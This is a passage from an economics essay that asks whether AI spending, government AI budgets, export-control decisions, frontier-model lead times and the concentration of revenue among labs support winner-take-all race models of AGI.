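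Investors who price everything correctly never move this economy from the low level to the high one. A high price at the start would need high enough returns at every later date to justify it, and from the low level no sequence of prices provides them. Temporary optimism can make the move possible. Investors see some good returns, conclude that capital will keep earning an extra return x, and bid up its price. If the extra return never arrives, they gradually revise their estimate:

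x after t years = (initial x) ÷ (1 + h × t),

where h is how fast they learn. If they start by expecting an extra 6 percent a year and h is 0.5, they expect an extra 3 percent after two years and 2 percent after four.

The outcome depends on whether companies install enough capital before optimism fades. As capital accumulates, the economy needs less optimism to keep moving toward the high level, and eventually it needs none. If it reaches that point, share prices drift down and the capital remains. If investors lose faith sooner, prices crash and the economy returns to the low level. Moderate optimism that lasts can therefore bring the economy to the high level when stronger but briefer optimism would not. Investors may lose heavily even in a successful boom, because they fund the buildout by buying shares at prices that can't last.

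If AI spending works this way, investors will get lower returns than Wachter and Wachter infer from that spending. A later crash in share prices wouldn't prove that AI was worthless, since prices fall in both of the model's outcomes. The model has no race or winner, so it can explain a large buildout without any prize for being first.

If we apply the model to data centers, its assumed depreciation rate of 5 percent matters a great deal. At that rate, 77 percent of the capital remains after five years, compared with 24 percent at the 25 percent rate that Wachter and Wachter assume. A boom in chips would have to last much longer than a boom in buildings to leave as much capital behind.

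### Suppliers that finance their customers

A supplier's sales are weaker evidence of demand when the supplier funds its customers' purchases. In October 2026, Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion in a share sale by Meta, one of its largest customers. The chipmakers AMD and Broadcom were also interested in investing, which could bring the three companies' total to as much as $5 billion.

Suppose Meta spends the $3 billion on Nvidia chips that cost Nvidia a quarter of their price to make. Nvidia gets its $3 billion back as revenue, so it has in effect exchanged chips that cost $750 million to make for $3 billion of Meta's shares. The deal can pay off for Nvidia even if those shares lose half their value, provided that Meta wouldn't have bought the chips otherwise and Nvidia couldn't have sold them to someone else. Treating Nvidia's investment and Meta's order as two separate signs of confidence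 in AI would mean counting the same money twice.

This example is too small to explain Meta's spending, since $3 billion is about 2 percent of its capital expenditure for 2026. Supplier finance matters more for companies that can't easily borrow, such as Anthropic, whose lease obligations Broadcom has partly guaranteed.

The telecommunications boom shows how such arrangements can fail. In 1998, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend the young network company Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and much of the money it had lent. Nvidia is taking less risk with Meta, which is profitable and had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

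### Railways and fiber

Britain's railway boom was much larger relative to the economy than the AI buildout has been so far. Spending on railway construction reached roughly 7 percent of national income in 1847, compared with 2.4 percent of American GDP for hyperscalers' spending in 2026. Railway shares about doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost around two thirds of their value by 1850. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850.

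Many telecommunications companies relied on the same false claim, repeated by executives, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year. By 2002, press reports put the share of installed fiber in use at under 5 percent. An observer in 1999 who treated each company's spending as a separate forecast would have counted the same mistake many times.

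Both booms left behind something useful, as in Caballero's successful ending, although investors lost heavily. Trains ran on the tracks for generations, and internet companies later bought the fiber cheaply. Neither boom shows that the builders correctly estimated their own earnings. AI companies have stronger evidence of demand than the fiber companies had, because customers use new capacity almost as soon as it is ready, but unused chips won't stay useful for decades as fiber did.

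### When managers spend too little

Managers' private interests can also hold spending down. Suppose a $100 billion project has a 15 percent chance of earning $1 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected payoff is $150 billion, so shareholders with many other investments should want it. But a hired chief executive may turn it down because he would probably lose his job if it failed. In that case, the company's budget understates the prize its managers expect.

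Such caution is common. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed financial executives and found that 55 percent would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even at a small cost in value. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) found that when state laws protected American companies from hostile takeovers, managers built fewer new plants and closed fewer old ones, whereas Jensen's theory implies that they would build more.

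Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. In the same November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. If a company cuts its budget, its managers may have lowered their estimate of the prize, or they may only have found that spending less makes it easier to raise money and keep their jobs.

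## Government AI budgets and claims of decisive advantage

A government that expects AGI to determine which state dominates the world has reason to fund it even if no company could profit from it. Its budget could therefore reflect part of the prize that share prices do not.

### Who claims that AGI would be decisive

The claim that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage has three steps. First, the state gets AGI before its rivals. It then uses AGI to improve its weapons, its economy and AGI itself too quickly for them to catch up. Finally, its lead becomes so large that even rivals with nuclear weapons can't resist it. An official who accepts only the first two steps expects AGI to provide a useful lead but not a decisive one.

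The most explicit call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body with no money to spend. In November 2024, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. This was the commission's top recommendation, but it named no sum. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China. In the defense policy act of December 2025, Congress instead ordered a Pentagon committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading.

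The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" and predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country can have the largest ecosystem without being first to AGI. A month later, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, rejected the stronger claim that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. He wrote on X that leading models were clustering around similar performance rather than pulling far ahead of one another. Vice President JD Vance had come closer to the stronger claim in May, though he described the harm from losing the race rather than the gain from winning it. He told the New York Times that if the United States alone paused, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

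Statements from autumn 2026 are easy to misread because President Trump has renamed the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that the new term originally meant something else. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called winning the "global super intelligence race" a "national security prerogative" (Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (2026)), but under the new terminology he could have meant any AI. He also said the United States needs to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which suggests a lead that a country must keep defending. Trump has stressed money, writing that states could become "RICH" from super intelligence (RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent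 in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

Chinese official language puts more weight on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, with AI devices and agents reaching more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models a year behind the best. Official language also includes competition. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI was a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technology, and a 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose models. Public documents may understate military aims.

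### What governments spend

Most of the new American money has only been requested. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $48.9 billion for AI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The request consists of $46.0 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified, and $0.5 billion for other AI projects. MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as funding for a multi-year effort, so the amount spent in any one year could be smaller.

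The overview gives ordinary purchasing reasons for the infrastructure, although it introduces them by saying the infrastructure will "build enduring strategic advantage", which sounds like the claim about AGI. The military has been buying separate clusters of chips as needs arose, and a shared system would waste less and give the government more buying power.

The same request includes $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group in charge of autonomous warfare received $225.9 million the year before. Today's AI can already fly drones, so a large drone budget, though relevant to military AI, isn't evidence that officials expect AGI.

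Totals for "AI spending" can mix very different kinds of money.

- **Research.** Civilian agencies have recently reported about $3 billion a year.
- **Procurement.** Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found $4.2 billion for the infrastructure program in the Pentagon's purchasing accounts. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for supercomputers that probably overlaps with the $46 billion, so adding the two would count some money twice.
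- **Subsidies.** The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion over five years for chip factories and research.
- **Loans.** The Pentagon wants $20 billion to support up to $200 billion of lending to strategic industries, including but not limited to advanced technology. The $20 billion is roughly what it expects the loans to cost, so counting all $200 billion as spending would overstate the cost tenfold.

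The table below shows one year's funding as a share of that year's GDP. For the Manhattan Project and Apollo, it uses the peak year, based on figures that Deborah Stine compiled for Congress in 2009. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its $1,072.7 billion defense bill at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a U.S. GDP of about $33.3 trillion for fiscal 2027.

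| | One year's money | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, 2026 | $810 billion | 2.6 percent |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4 percent |
| South Korea's proposed AI budget, 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | 0.4 percent |
| Chinese government AI investment, 2025 (estimate) | 400 billion yuan | 0.3 percent |
| US defense AI request, fiscal 2027 | $48.9 billion | 0.15 percent |
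| US chip subsidies and research, yearly average | $10.5 billion | 0.04 percent |
| British AI plan, yearly average | £0.5 billion | 0.02 percent |
| US civilian AI research | $3 billion | 0.01 percent |

A program as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project would cost about $133 billion in its peak year, 2.7 times the American defense request. The five hyperscalers are already spending more than six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, although much of that money goes to serving ordinary customers.

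The Chinese figure is a mid-2025 estimate by Bank of America, and it may include money that the state hopes to get back. China's national AI fund, for example, has about 60 billion yuan in total and buys stakes in companies. Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan over five years is separate and is mostly financing that companies will have to repay.

Governments' spending on AI does not correspond to their claims of decisive advantage. South Korea's stated goal is only to become one of the top three AI powers, but its AI budget is a larger share of GDP than the American request. South Korean and Chinese companies invest far less in AI than American ones, which gives their governments more reason to contribute. Britain also has much less private AI investment than the United States, but its government spends little.

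### Why the American government spends so little

Officials who take the danger of losing to China seriously should find the $48.9 billion defense request cheap. Suppose they think that coming second would cost the United States 10 percent of GDP every year, forever. At a 5 percent discount rate, that loss has a present value of 200 percent of GDP, or about $67 trillion. The request would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of coming second by about 0.07 percentage points. Officials who decline to spend that much must expect a smaller loss, think public money would hardly change the odds, or face some obstacle.

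They may not believe the claim, though the budget request is only weak evidence of this. The administration put the $46 billion in a separate $350 billion package, where its chances were much worse than in the regular $1.1 trillion budget. That package also requests slightly more for critical minerals ($48.7 billion) and $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other facilities. But according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Pentagon argued that the separate package suited large one-time investments. The White House may also have thought that popular programs would help the package pass.

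Cuts to other programs would reveal more about what officials believe. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the military might have to buy fewer traditional weapons if the package failed, MeriTalk reported. If the Pentagon gives up weapons to pay for AI infrastructure, it will be hard to argue that officials disbelieve the claims of decisive advantage. Disbelief will look more likely if the Pentagon keeps the weapons and drops the infrastructure.

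Private companies may already be paying for most AI development, which would give governments less reason to spend. There was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942, so the government had to pay for the Manhattan Project itself. When Trump announced the Stargate data center project at the White House in January 2025, the promised $500 billion was to come from companies. Adding $48.9 billion to the hyperscalers' 2026 spending would raise the total by only 6 percent. Part of the defense request is also for things that companies have little reason to build, such as computing centers beside military commands and portable ones for the field, although it includes a "strategic training core" too. If governments increased their own spending when private investment fell, that would support this explanation.

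A government might instead plan to take control once a lab succeeds, which would give it good reason to wait while investors pay for the failures. The Defense Production Act already lets the US president force companies to put government orders first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude, according to press reports. When Anthropic refused, the administration ordered agencies to stop using its products. The threat suggests that officials think they can compel a lab without funding it. But it would be strange for a government to cut off a leading lab if it expected to need that lab's technology to dominate the world.

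Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Clayton, may recommend steps toward more government control. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will consider whether labs must tell the government about security breaches, and that its report is due within 120 days. That duty would be a small step. It would be much stronger evidence that the state expects to take over if it obtained legal rights to a lab's models or drew up detailed plans to run a lab under its command.

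Secret budgets could hide some spending, as they did during the Second World War, when most members of Congress didn't know what the Manhattan Project was. But the United States requested about $115 billion for all its civilian and military intelligence in fiscal 2026, and a secret AI program with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost more than that. The Pentagon has other classified programs, but chips and electricity are harder to hide than money. A program of a few billion dollars could stay secret, while one of $100 billion would probably show up in chipmakers' sales.

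Researchers' behavior might also reveal a secret program. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably building a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a similar disappearance of papers would be harder to interpret. An unexplained movement of researchers from labs into government jobs would be stronger evidence.

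Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on October 1, and stopgap funding runs only to December 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The AI infrastructure program is probably getting no money now, because stopgap laws usually prohibit new programs and Defence Blog found no money for it in 2025 or 2026.

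The $350 billion defense package may never pass. McDougall (2026, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*) judged that it was probably no longer an option after the midterm elections. Trump called for it again on November 12 (Rainey 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

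Delay is only part of the explanation, because senators have also had to choose what to fund. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense system, while MeriTalk reports $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. If all of this comes out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion is left for everything else, so the AI infrastructure program could get at most a small part of its $46 billion. The committee objects to relying on one-time money, so it might still fund AI computing steadily in later years. If it keeps choosing missiles over computing after the budget fight ends, delay will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of funding.

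Congressional delay also doesn't explain why the administration asked for so little. The full AI request was little more than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of GDP. Private funding explains the size of the request better than the other readings do, because it accounts for both the small public budget and the enormous private one. But a government could rely on private funding whether it expected American companies to win a decisive prize or to produce ordinary economic benefits, so the budget alone can't show which it expects.

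### Costs that don't appear in a budget

Governments can also support AI companies by giving up tax revenue. A 2025 American law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately instead of over about six years. By my rough estimate, this saves a profitable company about $2 in today's money for every $100 of servers it buys. If $500 billion of the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 qualifies, the tax break is worth roughly $10 billion, more than three times the civilian AI research budget. But it applies to all kinds of equipment, so it is weak evidence of what Congress expects from AI.

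Export controls are more specific, because they give up sales to slow a rival. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China would become a $50 billion market for AI chips within two or three years. Losing that revenue would cost about 0.15 percent of American GDP a year, as much as the entire defense AI request. Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of the cost, so the government would pay less than the country as a whole.

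The real cost of export controls may be much smaller. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to American customers the chips it can't sell to Chinese ones, so it loses only the extra that Chinese buyers would have paid. The controls cost most when there are chips to spare. If officials keep them during a glut, they show that they are willing to pay more for a lead than they did during the shortage.

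In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the American government. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy legally, but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Formal rules issued in January 2026 required a review of each sale and capped the total.

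The decision puts a rough upper limit on what officials were willing to pay to keep China behind. Suppose Nvidia could sell China $20 billion of H200s a year that cost $5 billion to make. Blocking the sales would cost the United States $15 billion a year, including $5 billion in government revenue. Under the earlier assumption that coming second would cost $67 trillion, blocking them would be worthwhile if a year of sales raised the chance of that loss by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Officials who allow the sales must think they raise the risk by less than that, expect a much smaller loss, or believe that blocking them would help China too.

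Refusing to sell chips to China could help its chipmakers by giving them more customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument about Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, when he said the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. If Chinese companies keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer buyers and less money to improve its own chips. On this view, officials might allow the sales because they value the American lead highly. They also kept tighter controls on Blackwell chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, which is consistent with wanting to keep China dependent.

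The 25 percent payment fits this explanation less well. It either raises the price for Chinese buyers or gives Nvidia less reason to sell to them, and both weaken Chinese dependence. Washington may have wanted the money, or something from Beijing. The decision came less than two months after the two governments agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended some new restrictions on rare earths, minerals that American weapons and electronics makers need. If Washington allowed the sales partly to secure access to those minerals, nobody outside the negotiations knows how much that access was worth to officials.

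Later decisions on chip exports could help show which of these motives is strongest. If officials mainly want China to depend on American chips, they will probably allow better Nvidia chips as Chinese chips improve, because buyers would otherwise switch to local ones. If they mainly want revenue, they will probably base approvals on how much the sales would earn. If they approve or block chips whenever a trade dispute eases or worsens, they are probably using the chips as a bargaining tool.

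China's chip policy fits a long competition better than a short race with a single winner. Its government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and restricted purchases of the H200 in January 2026, giving up computing power that its labs wanted so that its own chip industry could grow. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the contest within a few years would have a strong reason to buy every chip it could get. But Beijing may instead have acted because it feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, or that the chips contained hidden security flaws, which Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about.

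## Whether fast following and falling prices contradict winner-take-all

Race models often assume that losers receive nothing or almost nothing. Outsiders can partly test this assumption in today's market for AI models by looking at how soon rivals match a leading model and who earns the money afterward.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

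These figures exaggerate how often rivals overtook one another, because Epoch counts models rather than labs. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but OpenAI was often replacing its own model. Its o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for a total of 194 days. Epoch's scores imply that OpenAI was ahead for all but about two months between September 2024 and early June 2026.

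But OpenAI's rivals were never far behind. By the same scores, Anthropic took about 7 to 12 weeks to match OpenAI's best released model in the first half of 2026. Some leads were also too small to measure reliably. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by 161 points to 160, but in the scores Epoch used for its count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is still 0.3 points ahead.

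Open-weight models follow at a greater distance. Epoch AI found that they were four months behind the best closed models on average from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For the four-month figure, Epoch counts an open model as caught up once its score is no longer lower by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't always release their best models.

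### What followers and customers pay

Followers seem to need less computation than leaders did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained its model with about a seventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. But Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and some of the saving probably came from general improvements in training methods rather than from copying OpenAI.

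The price of a fixed capability has fallen even faster. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 calculated that using a model that performed as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024.

Newer figures measure the average price customers pay, which also falls when they switch to cheaper models. The price of AI text processing fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. Ramp sells corporate cards and spending software, so it can see what its American business customers pay.

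Falling prices for old capabilities are weak evidence against winner-take-all. The newest model can stay very profitable while last year's capability becomes almost free, as long as customers want the newest. The price of the strongest models is better evidence, and it has fallen too. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. A lab with no close rival would have had less reason to cut prices.

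### Who earns the money

Revenue has become more concentrated while prices have fallen. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to models, up from 67 percent a year earlier. Google's share fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Ramp's data also show spending concentrated in the same two companies. aktiencheck.de's *Anthropic Aktie* reports that 58.7 percent of the AI computing spending Ramp tracked in the week to November 15 went to Anthropic and 37.2 percent to OpenAI. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, so they don't represent the whole economy.

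Open models have 19 percent of usage in Menlo's data but only 4 percent of spending, so businesses paid five to six times as much per unit of use for closed models. Part of that premium pays for better performance. But Björkegren cites two studies which found that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones, so customers must also be paying for something else, perhaps reliability or support.

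In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, whereas commoditization would push prices down toward cost. The margin is much thinner once research is included. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts third-quarter revenue at $1.70 for every dollar of computing, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so each model earns a lot for only a few months, and Anthropic has to spend much of that money on replacing it.

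The two leading labs have also changed places. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $17 billion in the third, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The real gap is smaller because the two labs count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI subtracts the partners' share, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a summary of an article in The Economist.

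Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while OpenAI was ahead on Epoch's index, so a technical lead, at least as broad benchmarks measure it, didn't secure most of the money. The two rankings could differ partly because of coding, which accounts for $34.0 billion of the $77.3 billion Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI applications. A broad index may not capture how well a model codes.

Anthropic's lead isn't secure either. In August, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was winning back spending from businesses. Minval Politika reports that OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts.

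Many customers can switch easily between Anthropic and OpenAI because they already pay both. Among the businesses Ramp tracks, 44.8 percent pay Anthropic and 40.6 percent pay OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent pay for AI at all. So at least 28.6 percent pay both, or about half of those that pay for AI.

Switching may become harder as companies build software around one lab's tools for AI agents. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey in which 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. The sample is small, and a single survey can't show whether these companies would leave for a better model.

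### Anthropic's 2023 forecast

Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull permanently ahead. That forecast of a leading group has done better than a forecast of a single winner, which would already look wrong because Anthropic and OpenAI have changed places in revenue.

Outsiders haven't caught up with the leaders, but they haven't fallen far behind either. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag of open-weight models has grown by only about a month. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, roughly matched the score of OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI, the new name for xAI, rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October.

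The forecast is about model generations after 2026, so nobody can settle it yet. It will fail if a company outside the leading group takes first place in 2027 or 2028. It would gain support if the followers' lag grew steadily. If the lag stays at four months, both sides could claim to be right, because followers would keep catching up to the leaders' earlier position while the leaders stayed ahead. The value of that lead depends on what a leader can do with it in four months.

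### Whether the prize lies beyond a threshold

Defenders of winner-take-all can reply that the prize goes to whoever first builds AI that can automate AI research, not to whoever wins today's customers. On this view, labs stay close until then because they buy similar chips and hire from one another. After that, the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research, and a small lead grows into a large one.

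Gan's scenario illustrates how a short lead could become important. The takeoff lasts 18 months, but the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about 3. A lab four months behind on the same path would have made less than half the progress when the leader finished. The same four-month lag would then mean a far larger gap in capability than before.

A lab that is far ahead for four months may still lose. A four-month lead gives it only a 57 percent chance of the prize against a single rival under the contest sensitivity that Gan fits, and a seven-week lead gives it 53 percent. The sensitivity would have to be about seven times as high for a four-month lead to give a 90 percent chance. Gan chose the sensitivity to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They show how much the threshold argument depends on the leader's ability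 to make a brief advantage permanent, for example by blocking its rivals' access to chips or customers.

If the advantage appears all at once, no present observation could contradict the threshold reply, because it is compatible with short leads, long leads and falling prices. It can be tested only after the threshold is crossed, when rivals shouldn't be able to match the leader within months and keep their share of the profits. Close rivalry today isn't evidence for the reply either, since an ordinary competitive market would look the same.

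A more gradual version can be tested now. If AI already speeds up research, and better AI speeds it up more, leads should be getting longer. The evidence for this is weak so far. No lead since 2024 has been nearly as long as GPT-4's, though open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind. But labs could all be speeding up at the same rate, in which case leads wouldn't lengthen until one lab's AI became much better at research than the others'.

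### Hidden leads and the cost of entry

Leads could also be longer than they look because labs don't release some of their models. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Keeping a model private may mean that a lab has something its rivals lack, but labs also hold models back for safety reasons.

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This suggests that no lab has a large hidden lead, because if one did, its next release should score far above the trend and rivals should need unusually long to match it. A lab that holds back its best model also gives up sales.

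These tests work only if the hidden models eventually become public. Nothing we can observe now could disprove the claim that a lab has a much better system it will never release, unless someone leaks the system or an outside evaluator gets access. If every leading lab is holding back a similar model, the labs are as close to each other as their released models are.

Another reply is that frontier models cost so much to develop that only a few companies can compete, even if none of them wins outright. This claim can be tested against present evidence, because it implies that a small company can't match the leaders cheaply and that revenue won't spread across many developers. Revenue is concentrated in two labs, which supports the claim. DeepSeek's low training cost is some evidence against it, but DeepSeek matched a model that was eight months old, which is easier than taking the lead.

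Accepting this reply also means accepting most of the case against winner-take-all. If three companies can each earn large profits, the developers' share of AGI's value may be enormous while the premium for finishing first is small.

### What changes if losers keep a share

In the Tullock contest formula, spending is proportional to the gap between the winner's payoff and a loser's. Compared with a contest in which losers get nothing, spending falls by half if each loser gets half of the winner's payoff, and by 80 percent if each gets 80 percent. These reductions are the same for any number of equal firms and any contest sensitivity for which the formula holds.

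The table compares this result with two models in which labs race by taking risks. The spending column assumes two firms, a winner's payoff of $100 and a contest sensitivity of 1. The safety column uses Armstrong and colleagues' model with five teams, and a value of 1 means complete safety. The last column keeps Gan's fitted contest sensitivity fixed.

| Each loser keeps | Spending per firm | Fall in spending | Safety level, five teams | Chance of catastrophe, Gan's three labs |
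|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $25 | – | 0.20 | 81 percent |
| 25 percent (Gan's baseline) | $18.75 | 25 percent | 0.27 | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | $12.50 | 50 percent | 0.40 | 49 percent |
| 80 percent | $5 | 80 percent | 1.00 | 12–33 percent |

The change from 0 to 25 percent makes little difference in Gan's model because labs that race for everything already put as much computing into research as the model allows. The range in the last row comes from two cases Gan reports, one with a slightly stronger incentive to race and one with a slightly weaker one.

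Spending might fall by less than the Tullock formula predicts, because firms also spend to get the technology sooner, as in Doraszelski's model of a patent race.

The result also depends on which losers keep a share. Suppose five firms compete for a winner's payoff of $100, and a second raffle among the other four picks a runner-up. If the other three get nothing, each firm spends $16 when the runner-up gets nothing, $21.50 when the runner-up gets $50, and $24.80 when the runner-up gets $80. Spending rises because firms are also competing for second place. But if all four losers kept $80, each firm would spend only $3.20.

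Two labs receive 86 percent of business spending on model access, so the current market looks more like the case where second place is valuable. Having two winners instead of one could therefore make the race more intense for companies trying to reach the top two.

### Why close competition can raise spending

The contest formula compares only winning and losing, but labs can also stay level. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argue in *Competition and Innovation* that tougher competition can make level firms do more research because it lowers what they earn while level.

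Suppose two equally advanced labs each make $40 billion a year in profit, and a lab that pulled one step ahead would make $100 billion. Pulling ahead is then worth $60 billion a year. If a price war cuts profits to $10 billion for each equally advanced lab and $90 billion for a lab with a lead, every lab makes less, but pulling ahead is now worth $80 billion a year.

A lab that has fallen behind responds in the opposite way. If it earns nothing now and has to catch up before it can overtake, the price war cuts the reward for doing so from $40 billion to $10 billion, so it may give up. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied British firms from 1973 to 1994 and found that innovation, measured by patents, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The pattern was stronger in industries where firms were technologically close.

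The leading AI labs are close in capability, so falling prices could be one reason they spend so much on research. A price war therefore isn't evidence that labs see less reason to get ahead.

Fast imitation works against this effect, because a lead is worth less if it ends sooner. In the example, a lead worth $80 billion a year brings in only about $11 billion if it lasts seven weeks. Labs might still pay for a series of such leads, or to avoid being behind. But if rivals could match every advance immediately, pulling ahead would earn nothing extra, however low prices had fallen.

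### One winner today or one winner at AGI

The evidence contradicts the assumption that one company takes the whole market for today's AI models. The lead in revenue has passed from one lab to another, many customers pay both, and the runner-up earned well over half as much as the leader in the third quarter of 2026. A model of the race for this market should therefore assume that losers keep a substantial share.

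Today's close rivalry is much weaker evidence against a single winner at AGI than against a lasting single winner in today's market. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on both questions. She thinks this rivalry had an 80 percent chance of appearing if AGI will have one winner and a 90 percent chance if it won't, so she should lower her probability of one winner at AGI only from 50 percent to 47 percent. If she thinks the same rivalry had only a 5 percent chance of appearing in a market with one lasting winner, she should lower her probability that today's market has one from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

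These probabilities are invented, and someone who expects AI research to speed up gradually could reasonably choose numbers that make today's rivalry stronger evidence against a winner-take-all outcome. For that person, the most useful new evidence would be whether leads grow as labs hand more of their research to AI.
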